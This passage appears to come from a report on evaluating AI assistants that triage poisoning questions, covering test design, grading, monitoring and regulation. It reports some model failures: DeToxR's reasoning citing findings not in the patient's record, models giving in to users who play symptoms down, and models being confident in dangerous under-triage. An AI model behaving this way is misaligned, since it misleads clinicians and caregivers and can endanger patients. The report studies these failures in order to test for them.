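Oberländer, Bani-Harouni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Diagnostic Reasoning for Decision Support in Toxicology*, applied reinforcement learning to 870 cases of adults poisoned by several drugs at a Munich hospital. Their model, a version of Qwen3 4B called DeToxR, used the patient's history, examination findings and vital signs to predict which of 14 types of substance the patient had taken. Laboratory tests supplied the correct answers. Apart from a bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the F1 score:

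F1 = 2 × found ÷ (2 × found + missed + invented)

"Found" is the number of substances that the model correctly named, "missed" the number it left out, and "invented" the number it wrongly added.

The researchers trained the model on half the cases and tested it on 30%. Its overall F1 score rose from 52.6% to 63.7%, compared with 58.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. It found 64% of the substances, up from 46%, but the share of its predictions that were right hardly changed.

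On 25 cases, DeToxR found 62% of the substances and a toxicologist found 36%. But 15 times it wrongly named a substance that the toxicologist had correctly ruled out, and the reverse happened 6 times. Its written reasoning sometimes cited findings not in the patient's record, so a clinician could not rely on the explanation even when the prediction was right.

DeToxR predicts substances, not urgency. Its reward gives missing an opioid the same weight as missing cannabis, and missing a substance the same weight as predicting one that wasn't present. For exposure questions, the reward would have to depend on whether the person needed hospital care. The training cases would have to include many harmless exposures at home, because a model trained only on hospital patients has no examples of people who could have stayed home.

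### Using confidence to pass cases to a person

An assistant could pass a case to a poison centre when its confidence is low, but this protects people only if confidence falls when the advice is dangerously wrong. Zhu and colleagues checked this for severe under-triage, in which a model gave level 4 or 5 to a patient recorded as level 1 or 2. Among the models that made enough of these errors to assess, most were about as confident in them as in their correct answers, or more confident. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident in these errors.

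That is encouraging for newer models, but a lower average doesn't prove that a confidence threshold would catch most dangerous errors without also handing over many correct answers. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) tested a handover rule based only on confidence in five models. Their average confidence was between 0.83 and 0.95 and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. After being tuned on practice cases, the rule changed none of the models' decisions.

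Even when a model is highly confident in a disposition, the risk can also be well above the cut-off. A model that is 80% confident that a child can stay at home is leaving a 20% chance that he can't. If the cut-off for hospital is 2%, a rule that hands over only when confidence is below 80% could keep him at home at ten times that risk. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) instead treats handover as a decision made by weighing confidence against stated penalties, and describes fine-tuning models on worked examples of that reasoning. This still requires well-calibrated confidence.

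Missing facts, such as the product's identity or a confirmed dose, are a safer reason to hand over the case, and a developer can check for them with fixed rules.

These rules matter because models often fail to collect the facts. Zhu and colleagues also had the models interview simulated patients for up to ten rounds. The models obtained 58% to 68% of the facts that patients could report, but only 43% to 57% of those about medical history and medicines taken at home. In that category, GPT-5.6 obtained 54% and Claude Fable 5 obtained 51%. For a possible poisoning, the assistant should therefore keep a list of required facts, including any other medicines taken, and not advise staying at home until it has them.

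## Testing an assistant before and after release

A test of an exposure assistant needs two sets of cases. A random sample of real questions shows how often the assistant raises needless alarms, but it contains too few serious cases to show how often the assistant misses one. A set of emergencies shows how often the assistant misses serious cases, but it can't show needless alarms because every case in it warrants an alarm.

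### Collecting the cases

The first test set should be a random sample of the public's calls to poison centres, so that crayons, double doses and button batteries appear as often as they do in real calls. A sample of 1,000 is enough to measure over-triage well. If the assistant sends 10% of the harmless cases to hospital, the true rate is probably between 8% and 12%. But if 2% of calls are serious, the sample will contain only about 20 serious cases, too few to measure under-triage well.

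The second set should therefore contain several hundred serious cases, chosen by outcome, such as the patient needing an antidote or intensive care. Choosing them by keyword is easier but less reliable. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, searched messages to an online doctor service for emergency terms and the doctors' replies for advice to seek urgent care. Only 26 of their 300 test messages were emergencies. Keywords also favour dramatic cases over messages such as "My son ate some of my iron tablets but he's playing happily", which contains no emergency term.

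A poison-centre record is a specialist's summary, so someone has to rewrite it as the message a parent might have typed, including only what the parent would have said at first. The tester supplies the other facts only if the assistant asks. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) uses a simpler version of this design for general illness. It splits 500 cases into 1,059 stages, each adding to what the patient has disclosed, and the right action can change from one stage to the next. GPT-5.5 drafted the cases, and a doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee reviewed the difficult ones, so the labels are weaker than those a panel of toxicologists would provide.

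After release, the developer can use the assistant's logs, with users' consent, to add test questions on topics poison centres are rarely asked about, such as illegal drugs.

Part of the test should stay secret, because a model may have trained on any case that is online. Hua and colleagues keep half of their final test stages out of the public release. The people who tune the assistant shouldn't see the final cases either. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that cut-offs chosen to produce at most 10% false alarms on practice cases produced 15% to 16% on new ones.

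### Labelling them

At least three toxicologists should label each case separately before they discuss it, because a disagreement between two leaves no majority. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that doctors judging chatbot answers disagreed on 22.5% of items. Since 94% of the items had exactly two raters, most of the disagreements were ties.

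If five toxicologists label each case, the tester can accept any disposition that at least two of them chose. For example, if two choose home and three choose the poison centre, either answer counts as correct. But if two choose home and three choose hospital, the case probably leaves out a fact about which they made different assumptions, such as whether the child was alone with the tablets. The tester should add that fact and ask for new labels.

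The HealthBench data suggest that describing test cases more fully would help doctors agree on labels. Doctors disagreed on 28.0% of items when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, but on only 13.4% when medical knowledge was uncertain, about the same as when nothing was uncertain. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so doctors will still label some cases differently even when the tester describes them fully.

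### Probes for dose questions

Real calls rarely differ in just one detail, so comparing them can't show which detail changed the advice. Probes are written cases that change one detail at a time. These examples use the 12-kilogram American child and the US-strength paracetamol syrup, with a measured amount missing.

| Probe | Example | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Either side of the threshold | 70 mL and 80 mL (187 and 213 mg/kg) | Home for the first, poison centre or hospital for the second |
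| Rising dose | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 110 mL | Advice never becomes less urgent as the dose rises |
| Missing fact | 70 mL, but no strength given | Asks for the strength |
| Changed units | 26.5 pounds instead of 12 kilograms | Same advice |
| Changed wording | "Tylenol" instead of "acetaminophen" | Same advice |
| Playing it down | "He's probably fine, right?" added at the end | Same advice |

The rising-dose check doesn't need a reference label. If an assistant sends a child to hospital after 70 millilitres and keeps the same child at home after 90, at least one answer is wrong, whatever the threshold. A program can therefore run thousands of these checks without a toxicologist. The same check works for a lighter child or an added danger sign, since neither should make the advice less urgent. It doesn't work for time, because someone who still feels well 36 hours after one accidental overdose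 of paracetamol needs less care than someone who asks after two hours.

An assistant that tells everyone to call the poison centre passes every rising-dose check, so the tester should also use the pairs around the threshold to confirm that the advice changes somewhere between the lowest and highest dose. A very close pair, such as 74 and 76 millilitres, is good for finding arithmetic errors or a threshold from the wrong country. But the two children in such a pair are in almost equal danger, so the tester should report these failures separately from dangerous misses.

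In tests of general triage, current models often fail to ask for missing facts. Hua and colleagues told 11 models to be brief, safe and action-oriented, and when the right action was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of replies did so. A study by You and colleagues had five models choose between asking for information and three levels of care. Asking was right at 37 of 135 stages, and the best model, GPT Sol, chose it at 10 of those 37. The researchers had switched off or minimised the models' reasoning, so the same models might do better in normal use.

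An assistant can also ask too many questions. Jev, one of the five models, gives a probability for each option instead of writing a reply. It recognised 3 of the 37 stages that needed a question. When You and colleagues asked it separately whether the information was sufficient, it recognised 36, but it also judged the information insufficient at 54 of the 98 stages that already had enough. A test should therefore include complete messages and count needless questions as errors.

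The tester should send each unchanged message several times before testing new wording, so that chance variation in the advice isn't mistaken for an effect of the wording. Rewording the question about sufficiency changed 15 to 17 of Jev's 135 decisions, whereas repeating it word for word changed one or two. When testing users who play the matter down, the tester should also continue for several turns, because the models in MedPRESS gave in far more often by the fifth answer than in the first.

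### Which errors cost most

Testers need to measure under-triage and over-triage separately at each level of urgency, because an assistant can do well on the most common level and badly on the others. The size of the error matters too. Zhou and Li call under-triage severe if the advice is at least two levels too low. By that definition, if a child needs the emergency department after an exposure, telling the parents to keep the child at home is severe under-triage, but telling them to ring a poison centre first is not.

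Choosing an assistant by a single average score can mean passing over the one that under-triages least. Zhou and Li ranked models by *macro-F1*, the F1 score calculated for each level of care and then averaged, so that rare levels count as much as common ones. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest macro-F1 of their four leading language models but the lowest under-triage rate of any model tested, at 5.3%.

Accuracy has the same weakness. Suppose two assistants each answer 1,000 questions, 20 about people who need hospital care and 980 about people who can stay at home, and both get 900 right. As before, a missed poisoning carries a penalty of 50 units, a needless hospital trip 1 and a needless call 0.05. Telling a seriously poisoned person to call counts as correct.

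| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed poisonings | 1 | 9 |
| Needless hospital trips | 59 | 11 |
| Needless calls | 40 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Cost per 1,000 questions | 50 + 59 + 2 = 111 | 450 + 11 + 4 = 465 |

Assistant B's errors do about four times as much weighted harm as Assistant A's, although B sends far fewer people to hospital unnecessarily. The tester should also check how much this result depends on the weight given to each kind of error. Here, A is better whenever a miss is more than about six times as bad as a needless trip, so people who disagree about the exact ratio can still agree that A is better if they all put it above six.

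In practice, the tester would measure the miss rate on the emergency set and the false alarm rates on the random sample, then combine them in real proportions:

cost per 1,000 = 20 × miss rate × 50 + 980 × (needless hospital rate × 1 + needless call rate × 0.05)

If the developer simply pooled the two sets, the cost would depend on how many emergencies the tester happened to collect.

Testing calibration also requires cases in their real proportions. Even then, a useless model can have a low expected calibration error. You and colleagues included a baseline that ignored the patient's message and always stated how common each action had been in the practice cases. Its expected calibration error was 0.009, compared with 0.133 to 0.317 for the five models. Its Brier score, which also reflects how well a model tells cases apart, was 0.730, worse than Jev's 0.610. Developers should therefore report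 a proper score, such as the Brier score, alongside the calibration error and compare both with such a baseline.

### How many emergencies to test

Suppose an assistant misses a share *r* of emergencies. The chance that it misses none of *n* different emergencies is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

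Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = −3.0. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so *r* is about 3/*n*. The limit rises to about 4.7/*n* if the assistant misses one emergency and to about 6.3/*n* if it misses two.

| Emergencies tested | Upper limit, no misses | Upper limit, one miss | Upper limit, two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 11% | 17% | 22% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
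| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The four leading language models in Zhou and Li's test made no severe under-triage errors on 26 emergencies. The researchers estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling these results, which gave an interval from 0% to 0%. That interval is far too narrow, because resampling results that contain no errors can never produce one. The true error rate could be as high as 11%, as the first row shows. The researchers caution that their result does not guarantee safety.

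With 20 serious cases per 1,000 questions, a miss rate of 11% would add about 110 units to the error total, roughly as much as all of assistant A's errors. A miss rate of 1% would add 10. About 300 emergencies is therefore a reasonable minimum for the whole test. That is still too few to judge any single poison, because an assistant that misses none of 30 battery cases could still have a miss rate of about 10% for batteries.

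Only different emergencies count towards *n*, so 16 variations of one case count as one.

### Grading conversations

A real assistant writes a reply instead of picking a disposition, so a grader has to decide which one the reply conveys. Language models do most of this grading because people can't read tens of thousands of replies.

In CARE-Bench, GPT-5.5 reads the patient's message and the reply, then codes the reply as one of four actions. It isn't shown the reference label because that might bias its reading. It also records whether the reply asks a question or gives ambiguous advice. Hua and colleagues illustrate why this is useful with the example of a user who wrote only that they felt dizzy. ChatGPT-5.5 told the user to sit down and sip water, then to call 911 if any of a long list of symptoms applied, and asked its questions only at the end. The advice is all defensible, but a dizzy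 person would struggle to find the next step in it.

Grading instructions need exact times for seeking care. In *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of online consultations, the grader puts "today or tomorrow" and "within the next few days" in the same category, and also uses that category for replies whose urgency it can't infer. The category is too broad for a paracetamol overdose. A vague reply should count as a failure, because a frightened parent can't infer the urgency either.

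*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) adds two sensible rules. A grader should accept any route to care that meets the clinical need, but give no credit for merely listing several routes. High scores elsewhere can't make up for a critical safety error.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known test of health conversations. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by doctors, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). Each criterion adds or subtracts points if a model grader finds that the reply meets it. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

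Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public version of the test, lists 482 conversations (9.6%) under emergency referrals. Doctors sorted these into emergencies, cases that are emergencies only under certain conditions, and non-emergencies. You and colleagues used the 453 that had one clear majority category: 139 emergencies, 180 conditional cases and 134 non-emergencies. The non-emergencies test for over-triage. When the five models had to choose a category, they rarely labelled a non-emergency as an emergency. The worst, GPT Luna, did so in 6 of 134 cases. The conditional cases were harder, and the models correctly identified 62% to 86% of them.

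HealthBench's usual score is a poor measure of triage because points for other qualities can make up for a missed referral. Suppose the criteria for a swallowed battery give 10 points for sending the child to hospital at once and 20 points for accurate, clear and complete information. A reply that does everything except send the child to hospital could score 67%. Developers who use HealthBench should therefore report scores on the referral criteria separately. HealthBench also covers health in general, so a good score on emergency referrals is weak evidence that an assistant applies dose thresholds for poisons correctly.

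Its successor, HealthBench Professional, is less relevant to parents. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 cases of clinicians' professional queries. For advice to the public, the emergency-referral conversations have been more useful as a source for other tests, including AcuityBench.

OpenAI uses both tests, along with panels of doctors. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), doctors compared replies by GPT-5.5 Instant with replies that other doctors had written without AI. They found that the model missed a warning sign or a necessary referral less often than the other doctors did. OpenAI doesn't report how often the model or the doctors missed one, or how often the model referred people unnecessarily.

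### How reliable are model graders?

In HealthBench, the grader GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other, with a macro-F1 of 0.709. Agreement between doctors is a modest standard, since Borgohain and Mariathas found that they disagreed on 25.8% of items about emergency referrals and 30.0% of those about seeking missing information, the two themes that matter most for exposures. More recent graders did no better in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, scoring 0.667 to 0.674 on a small sample of 52 original English cases, compared with 0.728 between doctors.

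The choice of grader can also change the scores. *MeditronFO* (2026) used Gemma-4-31B as the grader and gave GPT-OSS-120B a higher score at low reasoning effort than OpenAI reported for it at high effort. The size of the shift varied with the type of criterion, so no fixed correction could remove it. Two assistants' scores are comparable only if the same grader scored both.

Even a good grading model is too inaccurate to count rare misses. Suppose an assistant misses 3 of 300 emergencies, and the grader misreads 5% of the correct replies as too relaxed. The grader would report about 15 misses that never happened, five times the true number. Toxicologists should therefore read all 300 replies, which would take one person about five hours at a minute each. The model can grade the far more numerous replies about harmless exposures, with toxicologists checking a random sample. *AI Consilium*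 (2026) recommends comparing a grader with doctors separately for each criterion, since it may judge clarity well but urgency badly.

### Monitoring after release

No test can include every question people will ask. DHInsights reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acknowledges that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" and expects manufacturers to keep monitoring their products in use. A developer who builds on another company's model has another reason to monitor, because that company may update the model. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* notes that monitoring may have to cover the underlying model as well as the finished product. The developer should repeat the whole test after any change to the model, its instructions or the dose table, and at regular intervals in case something changed without notice.

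Poison centres can measure over-triage most directly. Staff could record whether an AI tool sent the caller, which tool it was, what it advised, and whether the caller had already planned to ring. Centres already record their own triage decision for each call. If a centre tells 95 of 100 callers sent by one assistant to stay at home, and most of them asked about old food, the developer knows to change the assistant's advice on old food. If most of the 95 instead asked about medicines and didn't know the dose, they may have had good reason to call.

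These records can't reveal false reassurance, because people reassured by a chatbot don't ring the poison centre. Some of them go to hospital later. When hospital staff ring the centre, the specialist could ask the treating doctor whether the patient consulted a chatbot first and how long they then waited. The answers would reveal individual failures but not how often they occur, because nobody would know how many people got the same advice and stayed well.

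To estimate how often people come to serious harm after the assistant tells them to stay at home, the developer has to follow up a random sample of them. If none of 3,000 people comes to serious harm, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. Reaching nearly all of a small sample by phone is better than reaching a third of a large one by automated email, as webPOISONCONTROL did. With users' consent, the developer could also match them to hospital records, as the New Zealand researchers did with callers, to include people who never answer.

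Users, doctors and poison centres also need an easy way to report an incident. The developer should keep the full conversation and the version of the assistant that produced it, so that a toxicologist can decide whether the advice was wrong and the tester can add similar cases to the practice set. Without these records, investigators have to guess what the assistant said, as doctors did when they tried to reconstruct ChatGPT's advice about bromide.

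Automatic checks for factual errors are useful but will miss much false reassurance. OpenAI reports that the share of health replies with a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. But "serious harm is rare" and "many children are fine" are true statements that can lead a caregiver to keep a poisoned child at home.

A developer can measure how an update affects the number of calls to poison centres if it plans the comparison beforehand. The French surge is hard to interpret partly because Google launched its summaries across the whole country at once. A developer could instead release an update in some regions a month before the others. If calls rise from 100 to 130 a day where people have the update and from 100 to 110 elsewhere, the update probably added about 20 calls a day. Whether those calls are a problem depends on how many of the callers needed help.

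### Which regulations apply

In the United States and the European Union, the main legal question is whether the assistant counts as a medical device. That depends largely on the purpose its developer gives it.

US law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a device. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains the exclusion and adds that the agency's device policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers that meets the definition. But it gives little help in deciding which products meet it. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, notes that the guidance covers only tools for health professionals, not those for consumers. CITI Program, a training provider, describes decision support for patients and caregivers as "generally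 device territory". An assistant sold to tell parents whether a poisoned child needs hospital care would therefore probably be a device, but the status of a general chatbot that answers the same question is much less clear.

Designing the assistant for poison-centre staff wouldn't necessarily exempt it from regulation. According to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, software meant to support time-critical decisions is still regulated as a device. Many poisoning decisions are time-critical.

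The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices on 18 August 2026. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper rates risk by how strongly a tool directs the user and how much harm a wrong answer could do. An assistant that tells a parent to stay at home would rate fairly high on direction and high on potential harm. The paper also describes testing the finished product as users will meet it, "and not the foundation model standing alone", as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. For an assistant that answers exposure questions, this would mean testing the dose calculator, search results and phone numbers along with the model.

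None of this is binding yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it is neither guidance nor a change of policy. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency had yet to develop its policy in early November. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years.

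In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software that its maker intends for diagnosing, monitoring or treating individual patients. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher, and in class III, the strictest, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body has to assess software in these classes before sale, and the maker has to report serious incidents. Because a missed poisoning can kill, an assistant intended to assess individual exposures could well fall in a high class.

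Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act of 2024 has required providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless that is obvious. The act also classes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" and AI in many medical devices as high-risk, which brings requirements for testing, records and human oversight. It is debatable whether the triage category includes a chatbot that parents use at home. The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply to triage systems from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, so a developer needs to check which dates are in force.

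A company can also keep a health product out of Europe. In *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*, Pye (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had not yet launched ChatGPT Health in the EU, Switzerland or the UK. Parents there can still ask the ordinary ChatGPT the same questions, as callers to the French poison centres already do.
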